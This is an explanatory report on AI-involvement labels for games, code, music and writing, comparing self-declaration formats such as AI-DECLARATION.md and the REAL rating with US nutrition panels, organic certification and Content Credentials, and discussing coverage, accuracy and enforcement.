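# Labelling AI involvement in creative and software works: what food labels, software bills of materials and content provenance suggest about self-declaration

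## What an AI-involvement label says and who vouches for it

An AI-involvement label is a statement accompanying a book, song, image, game or program about whether, where or how far its makers used artificial intelligence. Game stores, social media platforms and code repositories now carry such labels, and the maker of the work usually fills them in. A label that the maker fills in is a self-declaration, even if the maker is required to provide it. People who design AI labels often borrow from food producers, software suppliers and photographers, who have dealt with similar problems for longer.

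In an invented example, two people make a small adventure game, *The Ferry House*. They used an image generator to make the backgrounds from their prompts. A coding assistant helped with the programming, and they pasted some of its output straight into the game. One of them wrote the whole script by hand in English, and a machine translation service translated it into Spanish and Japanese. A Spanish-speaking friend read through the Spanish, but nobody has checked the Japanese.

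### What the label could claim

The simplest label is a yes or a no. *The Ferry House* would get a yes, but so would a game that a model produced from start to finish. The independent games store itch.io therefore asks makers who answer yes to also pick from graphics, sound, text and dialogue, and code, as leafo (2024) explained for the store in *Generative AI Disclosure tagging*. Our two developers would readily tick graphics and code. Text is harder, because ticking it would make their hand-written script look generated, while leaving it unticked would give Japanese players no hint that a machine wrote every line they are reading.

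DimwitLabs' *AI-DECLARATION.md*, a proposed standard file for software projects, lets a maker label each stage of the work or each folder separately. It has six levels, running from "none" through "assist" to "auto". The developers could label the programming "assist" and the folder of backgrounds "auto". But the whole project must take the highest level used anywhere in it, so the badge on the front page would read "auto".

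*The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for all media that has the same effect. It runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full AI), and the maker rates images, sound and text separately, then applies the highest score to the whole work. In the paper's example, a video game has human-written code and human-made 3D models, both at Level 0, and AI-generated music at Level 4, so the game gets a 4. *The Ferry House* would get at least a 4 for its backgrounds alone, and the label wouldn't show how much AI was used in the script. The rule does stop a maker from using an average to hide a large use of AI, which is presumably why two separate schemes have it.

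AIUL's *Assistance & Debugging v1.0.0* (2025), another label format, suggests more exact-looking entries, such as "5% debugging, 95% original". It is unclear what developers would base these percentages on. Lines of code, hours of work and lines that still needed fixing afterwards would all give different figures.

A label can also name the tool and the person who checked the result. The *AI Declaration Format*, a machine-readable file for software and other digital work, has fields for each tool, the date, who made the declaration and any review. Content Credentials, signed records that travel with a media file, can hold more detail. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) describes entries for the model, the exact region of an image or paragraph of a document that AI altered, and the degree of human oversight. The oversight entry may be the most useful for our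 game, since it would distinguish the Spanish text from the Japanese.

A detailed label can mislead readers through its layout alone, even when every entry is true. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, showed 32 people news articles with four displays of how journalists and AI had shared the work. A timeline organised by role made AI's part seem larger in articles that were mainly human, while a timeline organised by task made it seem smaller in articles that were mainly AI.

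### Who compels the label, and who vouches for it

People often confuse two questions about a label: whether the maker has to supply it, and what its content is based on. There are four main possibilities for the second. The developers of *The Ferry House* could fill in a form from memory. Their image generator could create a tool-made record each time it exported a background. An outside body could examine their project files and grant a mark under its own rules, which is certification. Or the store could run a detector, software that estimates from the finished work whether AI produced it.

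In food labelling, whether a label is required and who checks it are separate questions. A nutrition panel must generally appear on US food labels, according to the law-firm guide *What agency regulates food labeling?*, but the manufacturer fills it in and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve labels before sale. The organic seal is voluntary, but farmers who apply for it face a review of their written application and then a visit from an inspector, as the US Department of Agriculture (USDA (2012)) describes the process. People who cite food labels in the AI debate usually want the nutrition panel's familiar, standard layout. Starling Lab's *What Should a Nutrition Label for Synthetic Media Say?* (2026), for instance, describes a prototype that lists the source material, the use of generative AI, the evidence of origin, later edits and the areas where a reconstruction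 is uncertain.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a program. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, calls it "an ingredients list for software". Software tools can generate an SBOM, and those who cite it as a model hope tools can list AI use in the same way, so that the list no longer depends on what a developer remembers or is willing to disclose.

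Content Credentials come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares them to a tamper-evident packet that travels with a file, with a digital signature that exposes later changes. Supporters of Content Credentials want buyers to be able to check a file's history without taking the seller's word for it. The Linux Foundation's *How C2PA Helps Combat Misleading Information* likens the record to a nutrition label, although a Content Credential relies on a signed record rather than on the manufacturer's figures, as a nutrition label does.

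AI labels on game stores are most like the nutrition panel. Developers must complete Valve's *Content Survey* before they can sell on the Steam store. The survey includes a section on generative AI, and Valve's staff compare the answers with the game.

| Label | Does anyone compel it? | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition panel (US) | Yes, the law | The manufacturer's own figures |
| USDA organic seal | No | An inspector's visit |
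| itch.io AI form, for games | No | The maker's word |
| itch.io AI form, for art and sound packs | Yes, the store | The maker's word |
| Steam AI survey | Yes, the store | The maker's word, plus a staff comparison with the game |
| Content Credentials | Not by the standard itself | A signed record, usually from the tool |

Requiring labels may lead more makers to fill in the form, but it does not by itself ensure that anyone checks their answers. A reviewer at Valve who opens *The Ferry House*, for example, can't tell from the Japanese text how it was produced.

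Viewers often cannot tell whether an AI label comes from the creator's declaration, a record in the file or a detection system's estimate. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that all four let users label their own posts and also add labels automatically. YouTube's automatic labels draw on its own AI tools, C2PA data and an internal detection system. Instagram and TikTok show whether the creator or the platform applied a label, but YouTube does not.

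### Traces, thresholds and silence

The salt in a soup is a product property, which a laboratory can measure in the finished soup. Organic farming is a process property, which concerns how a farmer grew a carrot and may leave no measurable trace in it. This difference explains much of the contrast between the nutrition panel and the organic seal, because a test can expose a false salt figure at any time, whereas a false organic claim may come to light only if someone checks the farm or its records. Messer, Costanigro and Kaiser (2017), in *Labeling Food Processes*, reviewed the research on process labels and concluded that they can close the gap between what producers and consumers know, "under appropriate third-party or governmental oversight".

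AI involvement is mostly a property of the process used to make a work. Two identical lines of dialogue can come from a writer or from a model. Images sometimes carry visible signs of AI use, but these are unreliable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found no evidence in brain responses or eye movements that participants could tell AI-generated faces from human-made ones. An exception is AI that runs in the finished work. If *The Ferry House* called a language model during play to invent conversations, a tester could observe it. The comparison with SBOMs needs care, partly because an SBOM lists components that are actually present in the software. The *AI Declaration Format* makes the same distinction, describing SBOMs as inventories of parts and its own file as an account of how people used AI while making the work.

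Every scheme also needs a threshold for how much AI use, or what kind, calls for a label. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes the wording that Valve adopted in January 2026. It covers content that ships with the game and is consumed by players, such as artwork and localisation, and excludes "efficiency gains" from AI-powered development tools. So the backgrounds and translations of *The Ferry House* count, and the coding assistant apparently does not. Yet Valve's general documentation still lists code among the AI-assisted content that developers must describe. On itch.io, leafo told a developer that pasting generated code into a project counts, that asking a question purely for information does not, and that makers would have to use their best judgment. The game's two makers, answering honestly, would therefore declare AI code on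 itch.io but could leave it out on Steam.

Other sites set different thresholds for disclosure. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms, found 14 with disclosure rules. It contrasts the art site DeviantArt, which exempts images with a small and insignificant AI component, with the publishing site Medium, which exempts only aids such as grammar checkers, outlining help and fact verification. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes a draft European Union code with one icon for fully generated content and another for human work that AI has partly altered, and argues that the hard cases between minor help and material change remain open. Thresholds are easier to set for organic food because ingredients can be measured in a common unit, while a game's pictures, code and prose cannot. According to the certifier QIMA, a product needs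 at least 95% certified organic ingredients for the seal and 70% for the weaker phrase "made with organic ingredients".

Then there is silence, the absence of a label or of an entry within one. The schemes disagree about it in ways that matter:

- On itch.io a blank form means nothing in particular. The "No AI" tag appears only if the maker has explicitly answered no.
- Under DimwitLabs' specification, any stage of work that a maker leaves off a list of stages counts as "none".
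- C2PA's guidance treats a file without Content Credentials as unknown: either the tool did not write a record, or something stripped it out along the way.
- CISA wants the author of an SBOM to state whether a missing piece of information is unknown or deliberately withheld. The list of components itself should be complete enough that a recipient can treat an unlisted component as absent.

Buyers may ignore all of these definitions. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* notes that consumers may assume a product without a label lacks the attribute, and gives this as a reason why nearly every can of tuna in the United States carries a dolphin-friendly mark. If players reason the same way about AI, they will take an unlabelled *The Ferry House* for a human-made game, even though its makers have said nothing false.

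### What "reliable" means

The reliability of a labelling scheme should be measured by both coverage and accuracy. Coverage is the share of the works that should carry a label that have one, and accuracy is the share of labels that are true.

Suppose a store sells 100 games, 40 of which used enough AI to cross its threshold. The developers of those 40 declare AI use for ten, falsely claim "No AI" for 20, and leave the form blank for ten. Of the 60 games below the threshold, 30 are truthfully labelled "No AI" and 30 have blank forms. Coverage is 10 out of 40, or 25%, because it counts only games with the correct label. Accuracy is about 67%, because 40 of the 60 labels are true. But every label that declares AI use is true, so a player who looked only at those would think the scheme worked perfectly. If the store also ruled that a blank form means "none", the blank forms for the ten AI games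 would become ten more false statements.

Real figures are harder to get because someone has to establish the truth independently of the label. Rijsbosch and colleagues did this by having researchers examine a sample of 500 social media posts. Of the deepfakes they identified in contexts such as elections and public security, only 33% carried a label the platform had applied. This figure measures the coverage of one kind of label on one kind of content, so it can't be assumed to apply to books or games. It also excludes any deepfakes the researchers missed.

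There are five broad positions on labelling AI involvement. Supporters of voluntary self-declaration, including Goumiri and colleagues, rely on makers' integrity and public pressure to spread a common vocabulary. Supporters of compulsory labels draw on food law and want makers to have a duty to declare, with someone able to check what they declare. A third group wants software to record AI involvement as the work is made, on the model of SBOMs or Content Credentials, so that less depends on the maker's honesty. A fourth would certify human-made work instead, much as the organic seal identifies certain farms and leaves the rest unmarked. A fifth opposes labelling altogether, arguing that it tells buyers little they need to know and penalises makers who answer honestly.

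## The case for voluntary self-declaration

Only the two developers of *The Ferry House* know which parts of it they made themselves, so supporters of voluntary self-declaration propose asking them. Goumiri and colleagues considered the alternatives before proposing their REAL rating. They point out that detectors often flag human work as AI-made, especially when the writer is not a native English speaker. Signed records can disappear when someone compresses a file or converts it to another format.

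Voluntary self-declaration also takes little time. The AI Declaration Format's developers estimate that adding the file to a project takes about five minutes, according to *Provenance in the age of AI*, the Netherlands eScience Center blog post that introduces the format. Self-declaration also requires no paid inspectors or new laws.

The third argument is that a habit can spread without a regulator. DimwitLabs wants developers to add AI-DECLARATION.md as routinely as they add the other standard files in a repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code. The best known of these is the licence file, which tells other people what they may do with the code. Open-source developers adopted it without a regulator telling them to. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* uses a similar model, the Creative Commons licences for art and writing, which date from 2002 and now cover an estimated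 2.5 billion works online.

The spread of licence files is good evidence that developers will adopt a standard file, but weak evidence that they would fill in an AI declaration truthfully. An owner can hardly be wrong about a licence's terms, because the licence takes effect through the owner granting it, whereas an AI declaration reports past events and can be false. A closer precedent, which IBM Research also cites, is the system scientists use to state what each co-author contributed to a paper. That system does depend on honest reporting, but most major journals now require it, so it is no longer purely voluntary.

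DimwitLabs' specification includes the question "What if I lie?" It answers, "Well, that defeats the purpose entirely, doesn't it?", and calls the file "a social contract that we can trust". The specification neither checks declarations nor penalises false ones. Goumiri and colleagues also rely on honesty for their rating. They admit that this may seem optimistic, but note that people already trust each other to be honest about plagiarism and authorship.

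### Three formats for software

AI-DECLARATION.md is a short text file with a few labelled fields and a compulsory section for notes. The maker chooses from six levels:

- **none**: a person does the task alone.
- **hint**: a person does the task while the AI offers suggestions unprompted.
- **assist**: a person prompts the AI, which does part of the task.
- **pair**: the person and the AI do equal shares, and the person clearly understands how the result works.
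- **copilot**: the AI does the whole task but stops to ask for permission or clarification.
- **auto**: the AI completes the whole task by itself once prompted.

A maker can declare a separate level of AI involvement for each of six stages of work (design, implementation, testing, documentation, review and deployment) and for any file or folder. DimwitLabs argues that this lets sceptical readers go straight to the generated parts and check them, and lets developers show which skills went into the rest.

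*A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) proposes putting labels inside code written in the programming language OCaml. Each label has one of four values. The value "none" means no AI involvement, "ai-assisted" means a person wrote the code and AI edited or refined it, "ai-generated" means AI wrote it with human prompting and review, and "autonomous" means AI wrote it without human oversight. The values come from a proposal by Weekly (2026) for labelling individual parts of a web page, such as an AI-written sidebar next to a human-written article.

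A developer can label a whole package, and every module and function in it inherits that label unless a more specific label overrides it. If the package is labelled "ai-assisted" and one function is labelled "ai-generated", the second label applies only to that function. Madhavapeddy decided against relying on the project's change history because developers routinely condense and rewrite it, which erases the information about who wrote what.

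He has also instructed his coding agent to insert the labels as it writes, so part of the declaration starts as a tool-made record, which he then revises by hand. He changes a label to "ai-assisted" when he has edited the generated code, and removes it when he has substantially rewritten the code. His labels describe the current code and how far a person can take responsibility for it, whereas the levels in AI-DECLARATION.md describe how the work was done, which later editing cannot change.

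A file in the AI Declaration Format lists each AI tool, what the maker used it for and, optionally, the computing time and a rough proportion of human to AI work. According to the eScience Center post, its developers did not extend an SBOM format because those formats serve legal teams and security auditors, and are often too complex for one researcher or a small team. The format comes with a program that checks declarations for contradictions, such as a file that claims no AI use but lists three models. The program can't detect a tool that the maker left out, so the "validated" badge that projects may display shows only that a declaration is well formed and internally consistent.

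### *The Ferry House* in two formats

In AI-DECLARATION.md, the developers' file might look like this:

```
---
version: "0.1.1"
level: auto
processes:
  implementation: assist
components:
  art/backgrounds: auto
  text/spanish: auto
  text/japanese: auto
---

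## Notes

- We wrote the English script by hand.
- A Spanish speaker has read the Spanish text.
- Nobody has checked the Japanese text.
```

The specification has no stage for artwork or translation, and makers can't add one, so the developers have to declare both by folder. The overall level has to be "auto" because that is the highest level in the file. The notes contain what a Japanese player would most want to know, but while a person will find it there, a store's software probably won't.

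In the AI Declaration Format, the same facts might look like this:

```
schema_version: "1.0.0"
project:
  name: the-ferry-house
  content_type: software
ai_usage:
  used: true
  summary: "AI backgrounds, some AI code, machine
    translation. English script written by hand."
  level: moderate
  tools:
    - name: Example Image Generator
      type: assistant
      purpose:
        - image_generation
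    - name: Example Coding Assistant
      type: assistant
    - name: Example Translation Service
      type: assistant
declaration:
  date: "2026-12-01"
  declared_by: The developers
```

This version is better at showing which tools the developers used but worse at showing where the results ended up. The overall level also differs. "Moderate" is reasonable here, since the eScience Center post declares the same level for its own text, which Google's Gemini structured and refined. The same honest developers would therefore publish "auto" in one format and "moderate" in the other, and a player comparing two games by their headline levels would need to know which format each developer had used.

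### What a missing entry means

Suppose the coding assistant also wrote the game's automated tests, and the developers forgot about it. Their AI-DECLARATION.md file lists only implementation, and the specification treats every unlisted stage as "none". The file therefore covers all six stages and wrongly states that testing involved no AI.

Madhavapeddy treats a missing label as "unknown", so the same lapse of memory would leave one true statement and five unknowns. But a developer who used no AI, and therefore wrote no labels, then looks the same as one who used a lot and didn't disclose it. Madhavapeddy says his scheme creates no extra work for programmers who avoid AI, which is true only if they don't mind being listed as unknown. To be recognised as the human author, a programmer has to write "none". Madhavapeddy suggests that software could add this label automatically to code from before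 2022, when it is obvious that no AI was involved.

He removes the label from generated code that he has thoroughly rewritten, and regards this as claiming the code as his own. But under his rules, a reader would take the missing label to mean "unknown", or would apply whatever label the package carries.

"Unknown" seems the better default for a scheme that depends on memory, because anything a maker forgets then makes the label less complete but no less accurate. DimwitLabs' default gives more information with less typing and suits a maker who has kept good notes.

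### Formats for songs, prose and other media

The recording industry has chosen the simplest scale. In July 2026 its trade bodies, including IFPI worldwide and the RIAA in the United States, announced two voluntary labels for individual tracks. IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) defines a track as "AI-Generated" if AI produced all or the primary portion of its creative elements, such as the lead vocal or a key instrumental performance. A track is "AI-Assisted" if people performed the lead vocal and primary instruments and AI supplied some other expressive elements. The suggested icons are an upper-case "AI" and a lower-case "ai". Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* compares them to the parental advisory sticker for explicit lyrics.

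The marks cover only sound recordings, not lyrics, composition, videos or cover art. If a band performs a song whose words and melody came from a chatbot, the recording needs no mark. If a singer records her own song over an AI-generated guitar part, and the guitar counts as "key", she gets the same upper-case mark as someone who made a recording by typing a single prompt.

Adoption depends on the streaming services. Three days after the announcement, no major service had said it would use the marks, according to Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026). Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) reports that Apple Music told the industry in August that AI labels on songs would arrive later in the year. It is unclear whether these will be the industry's two marks.

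For scholarly writing, Parast has designed AI Usage Facts, a label that looks like a nutrition panel. Authors go through their work stage by stage, recording where they used AI, how heavily they relied on it and how they checked the results. The label then gives a class (Human, Cyborg or AI) and a rough percentage. Authors have to estimate this percentage from memory, whereas a food manufacturer can measure the salt in a soup. Parast accepts that authors could game the label and that it cannot guarantee honesty. The argument for the label is that completing it makes writers notice how they used AI, and Parast deliberately makes the form slow for that reason. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that declaring takes almost no effort. A two-minute form probably won't make anyone reflect much, and busy people may skip a longer one.

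IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit is a questionnaire with three main questions: how much of the work the person and the AI each did, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. It uses the answers to produce a short or long statement. The researchers attached one to their own paper, "AIA No AI 1.0", meaning that they wrote it without AI. The question about review would let the developers of *The Ferry House* distinguish the Spanish text from the Japanese, which most of the other formats can do only in free-text notes. IBM Research says that the toolkit relies on the honour system.

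The REAL rating, like the AI Declaration Format, is intended for every medium. The maker answers yes-or-no questions to score images, sound and text separately, with program code counted as text. Level 1 covers automatic tools such as spell-checkers, and Level 2 covers brainstorming with AI where a person produces the final version. Level 3 is for works containing some generated material that is not their main focus. Level 4 is for AI contributions comparable to a co-author's, or central to an image, and Level 5 is for material generated entirely from prompts. A text copied whole from a language model stays at Level 5 however much the author edits it. Madhavapeddy's scheme, by contrast, lets a programmer who thoroughly rewrites generated code drop the label.

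### Whether a norm is forming

Open-source software is the best place to look for a norm that has grown without a regulator, because projects publish their rules for contributors. For *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli searched the 2,000 most popular repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub for rules about AI in contribution guides, dedicated policy files and the files that instruct coding agents. They found such rules in 245 projects, added policies from 36 well-known projects and organisations, and classified all 281 by hand.

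Of the policies, 137 (48.8%) required disclosure, 131 gave no guidance on it, and 13 told contributors they need not disclose. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, covered 1,000 repositories and found a disclosure rule in 60 of 118 policies (51%).

The rules are very new. Hora and colleagues traced 92 dedicated AI policy files, of which eight were created in 2025 and 84 in 2026. They think AI policies are following the same path as contribution guidelines and codes of conduct, which began as improvised documents in individual projects and later settled into standard forms. The idea also shows small signs of spreading between programming languages. In *Disclosure of incorporation of LLM outputs in (e.g., Alire-indexed) projects*, an Ada user cites the OCaml proposal and asks for a similar field in Ada's package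 index.

No shared format has emerged so far. Most policies that specify a place for the disclosure put it in the description of the pull request, which is a contributor's proposed change to the code. Others, including the Linux kernel's, put it in the message attached to each saved change. Hora and colleagues counted 122 content requirements, of which 56 were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 were for the name of the tool, and only 16 were for the extent of AI use, which the graded scales are meant to measure. Projects' rules also conflict. RustPython asks for an "Assisted-by" tag and forbids the "Co-authored-by" tag that some coding agents add by default, while Apache Kafka accepts "Co-Authored-By".

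These policies are also weaker evidence for voluntary declaration than they appear from the numbers, because anyone who wants to contribute has to comply, even though no government imposed them. The policy of Deno, a tool for running programs, states that there is no penalty for using AI but that maintainers will reject a contribution if they suspect undisclosed use. A maintainer who reads the code closely and can refuse it has far more power over the contributor than a player has over a game developer. Hora and colleagues also cite a study of 385 policies that found more disclosure after projects adopted a policy, but those too are rules that somebody can enforce.

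The norm has not reached most projects, either. Even if all 137 disclosure rules came from the 2,000 popular repositories, they would cover less than 7% of them. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, reached a similar view of how rare such rules are. They started from 800 highly rated repositories and followed links from one policy to the next until they had 67 projects and organisations. They didn't set out to estimate how common each rule was, but sorted the projects by general approach. Some prohibit AI contributions, some set conditions such as disclosure and personal responsibility, and others apply their usual quality standards to everything and see no need for special AI rules.

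### Honest error

A maker can try to tell the truth and still get the label wrong. In January 2026 Avi Staiman, who trains researchers to use AI responsibly, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, about why so few authors declare their use of AI. He listed fear of the consequences first, but some of his other reasons involve no concealment. Software companies have built AI into word processors, email and search so smoothly that authors may use it without realising. Other authors don't know which uses they should declare. Staiman asks whether they must declare a search with Google Scholar Labs but not one with ordinary Google Scholar. One early-career researcher told him that he reports AI only when it did something he could not have done himself. This evidence comes from conversations, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. But the developers of *The Ferry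 House* could easily make one by thinking of their translation service as an ordinary utility and forgetting to list it.

Two people who know all the facts may still choose different levels. On the REAL scale, correcting grammar with a tool such as Grammarly is Level 1, while asking a language model to "lightly edit" a paragraph for spelling, grammar, clarity and conciseness is Level 3, even though both could produce the same corrections. The game's backgrounds might be Level 5, because they came entirely from prompts, or Level 4, because they are a central part of the game's visuals. The levels in AI-DECLARATION.md combine how much the AI did with how well the person understands the result, so a developer who lets an AI write a whole module and then studies every line could defend either "copilot" or "pair".

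To find out how much this matters, researchers could give several people the full history of the same work, ask each to grade it, and compare the answers. No such test appears to exist for any of these formats. The two research teams that studied open-source policies measured agreement between researchers classifying the policies. Hora and colleagues agreed on 162 of 180 classifications, or 90%. That suggests the policies' requirements are fairly clear, but it doesn't show whether two contributors would give the same code the same grade.

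In IBM's survey of 155 of its workers, how much credit people gave an AI depended on the amount and kind of work it did, whether it acted on its own initiative, and the quality and originality of the result. They also tended to give a person more credit than an AI for equivalent work. If makers judge their own projects in the same way, their labels will tend to understate AI involvement.

Supporters reply that a rough declaration is good enough. The documentation of the *AI Declaration Format* calls honest, approximate declarations "perfectly fine" and far more valuable than none. The image-processing project Kornia asks contributors to label their work as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated. Its policy states that the line between the last two is fuzzy, and the project promises not to punish anyone for choosing the wrong one.

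Fewer levels would produce more agreement, but part of the increase would be due to chance. Two people choosing labels at random will agree half the time with two labels and one time in six with six. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If raters agreed on 80% of works and chance agreement were as above, kappa would be 0.60 on a two-level scale and 0.76 on a six-level one. A future test of the music industry's two marks would need this correction to show that they work better than a finer scale.

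Whether coarse levels suffice also depends on how the reader will use them. According to Madhavapeddy's summary, people who responded to the OCaml proposal were mostly concerned about quality and security. A rough label works well for that purpose, because a reviewer can use it to decide which files to read closely, and an error of one level wastes only a little time. Kornia doesn't need a precise boundary because nothing important depends on it. In music, the choice between "ai" and "AI" determines whether listeners see a track as a human performance, yet a singer and her distributor could honestly disagree about whether the guitar part was "key".

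## The case for compulsory labels that can be checked: food labelling

US regulations fix the amount of food from which a manufacturer must work out a "serving". For ready-to-serve fruit for young children, for example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR 101.12 Table 2* (2026) gives 125 g. The amounts reflect what people usually eat at one time, so a manufacturer can't make a fatty snack look low in fat by declaring a very small serving. Manufacturers therefore have less to argue about than a singer and her distributor, who can disagree about whether a guitar part is "key" because nobody has defined the word for them.

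Supporters of compulsory AI labels point to the nutrition panel as a self-declaration that works. The manufacturer supplies the figures, just as the developers of *The Ferry House* would declare their own use of AI. But the law sets which figures must appear, their units and their layout, and it forbids false ones. Anyone who doubts a figure can buy the product and send it to a laboratory. On this view, shoppers can rely on the panel without trusting food companies, because a company that lied would be easy to catch.

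If this is right, a legal duty should raise coverage, and the threat of testing should keep the labels accurate. The evidence from food labelling is strong for coverage but more mixed for accuracy.

### How the US nutrition panel works

In 1973 the FDA began to require nutrition labels on foods with added nutrients and foods whose makers advertised a nutritional benefit. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 led to rules that extended the requirement to almost every food the agency regulates. The FDA's *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998), a manual for manufacturers, describes this history and explains how the agency checks their figures.

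Manufacturers choose how to arrive at those figures, though the FDA recommends laboratory analysis of each nutrient. A small bakery might use software that adds up the nutrients in its ingredients and allows for losses during processing. A trade association can collect measurements for a type of product on behalf of its members. If the FDA approves the resulting database, a manufacturer can use it to show that its labels comply.

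The FDA checks panels only after the food is on sale. The regulation known as 21 CFR 101.9(g) sets out the test:

1. The FDA chooses a lot, such as one day's production of the same snack in the same size of bag.
2. It takes one bag from each of 12 randomly chosen shipping cases.
3. A laboratory combines the 12 bags into a single composite sample and analyses it.
4. The FDA divides the laboratory's result by the figure on the label and expresses the answer as a percentage.

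The percentage needed to pass depends on the nutrient. If the manufacturer added the nutrient, as with vitamin C in a fortified drink, the composite must contain at least 100% of the declared amount. If the nutrient occurs naturally, 80% is enough. For calories, sugars, fat, saturated fat, cholesterol and sodium, which a manufacturer might be tempted to under-declare, the composite must contain no more than 120% of the declared amount.

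For an invented snack labelled 200 kcal, the limits would be:

| On the label | Limit | Composite passes with |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kcal | At most 120% | 240 kcal or less |
| 10 g fat | At most 120% | 12 g or less |
| 5 g protein, occurring naturally | At least 80% | 4 g or more |
| 6 mg vitamin C, added | At least 100% | 6 mg or more |

A result of 238 kcal is 119% of the labelled value and passes. A result of 246 kcal is 123%, which makes the snack legally "misbranded". Under the regulation, which OFW Law's *Declaring Small Amounts of Nutrients and Dietary Ingredients on Nutrition Labels* quotes, the FDA also will not act on a result that misses the limit by less than the normal variability of the laboratory method.

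The test is looser than it looks, because the laboratory measures the average of 12 bags. If six bags of a snack labelled 200 kcal contained 180 kcal each and six contained 290 kcal, the average would be 235 kcal and the snack would pass, although half the buyers would get 45% more than the label stated. Canada's food inspection agency, the CFIA, combines its 12 packets into three samples of four, which gives it some idea of the variation. A US manufacturer could also deliberately label a 240 kcal snack as 200 kcal and stay within the limit. Still, the size of the permitted error is known, whereas nobody can say how much error a label of "moderate" AI use permits.

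The same test applies to figures that manufacturers print voluntarily. The FDA made vitamin C optional on the US nutrition panel in 2016, but according to OFW Law, a company that still lists it must meet the same standard as for a compulsory nutrient.

### How accurate the figures are

Several teams of outside researchers have tested food labels without the manufacturer's help. Jumpertz and colleagues (2013), in *Food label accuracy of common snack foods*, measured the energy in 24 popular US snacks with a bomb calorimeter, which burns a sample and records the heat. The median snack contained 4.3% more calories than its label stated, and a quarter of the snacks were over by 13.7% or more. Extra food in the packet and understated carbohydrate explained nearly all of the excess. Most of the errors were well within the FDA's limit, though the sample was small and not chosen at random.

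Restaurant figures are less dependable. *Accuracy of stated energy contents of restaurant foods* (Urban et al., 2011) tested 269 items from 42 restaurants in three US states. The average stated and measured figures differed by only 10 kcal a portion, but 50 of the items (19%) contained at least 100 kcal more than stated. The researchers bought and tested 13 of the worst items again. These had averaged 289 kcal above the stated figure the first time, and they averaged 258 kcal above it the second. One day's oversized portions can't explain that, so either the published figures were wrong or the kitchens regularly didn't follow the recipe.

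Dishes with low stated calories tended to contain more than stated, which most affected diners who were trying to eat less. *The accuracy of stated energy contents of reduced-energy, commercially prepared foods*, an earlier US study of low-calorie meals, found that frozen meals contained on average 8% more calories than stated and restaurant meals 18% more.

Since April 2022, England has required food businesses with more than 250 employees to show calories on their menus. Finlay, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of menu calorie labelling in the England out-of-home food sector*, cite research showing that the share of businesses with calorie labels rose from 21% before the rule to 80% six months after. In 2024 they bought food from 60 outlets in Liverpool and Milton Keynes and sent it to an accredited laboratory. They analysed 59 suspicious-looking dishes separately. For 35% of the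 other 236 items, the stated figure was wrong by more than the 20% the rule permits.

Most of these errors don't look like attempts to make the food seem healthier. The menu overstated calories by more than 20% for 23% of the items, and understated them by that much for only 11%. Businesses may estimate calories from standard recipes or databases, and these methods often ignore how the kitchen cooks the dish. Local officers are supposed to check that labels are present and that the estimation method is appropriate. The official guidance doesn't tell them to test the food, and says they may be unable to.

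Weak enforcement only partly explains the gap between English menus and American snacks. A factory fills every bag by machine, while a pub cook pours the sauce by eye. AI use in a game is closer to pub cooking, because every project is different and the makers usually reconstruct afterwards what they did.

Even packaged food can carry very inaccurate figures. *Nutrient profiling assessment of packaged snack foods with nutrition-related claims* reports laboratory tests in India that found 0.3 g of fibre in a brand of millet chips labelled as containing 7 g. *Commonly consumed processed packaged foods in Bangladesh are unhealthy* reports a chutney with more than 15 times the fat stated on its label. These are extreme cases, but they show that a manufacturer can print a nutrition panel without measuring anything, and that an outsider with a laboratory can expose the error.

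### What happened while food labels were voluntary

The 1990 Act did not cover meat and poultry, which the USDA regulates. For raw cuts, the department began in the early 1990s with a voluntary scheme that asked shops to provide the nutrition information. It would leave the scheme voluntary as long as at least 60% of the companies it surveyed took part, but a later survey found that fewer than 60% did. The USDA proposed a compulsory rule in 2001, but labels did not become compulsory for major cuts and minced meat until 2012.

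Australia and New Zealand have run a longer and better-documented trial. Their Health Star Rating, launched in June 2014, is a front-of-pack label that rates food from half a star to five stars. In 2020, ministers set targets for voluntary use of 50% of intended products by November 2023, 60% by November 2024 and 70% by November 2025. "Intended" products are, roughly, packaged foods that must already carry a nutrition panel and whose composition can vary. If companies missed the last target, ministers would consider making the stars compulsory.

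Companies missed the uptake target by a wide margin. The Health Star Rating system's official uptake report (2026) found stars on 10,764 of 27,939 intended products in Australia (39%) and 6,834 of 19,021 in New Zealand (36%).

Manufacturers also left the stars off most low-rated foods, where shoppers would have learned most from them. Keaney, Maganja and colleagues (2024), in *Selective industry adoption of a voluntary front-of-pack nutrition label*, examined nearly 22,000 products on sale in Australia in 2023. Manufacturers displayed the rating on 61% of foods that earned five stars but on only 16% of those that earned half a star. The average rating was 3.4 stars on products that displayed one and 2.4 on products that didn't. Makers of high-fat salad dressings in the United States were similarly reluctant to use nutrition labels before the 1990 Act.

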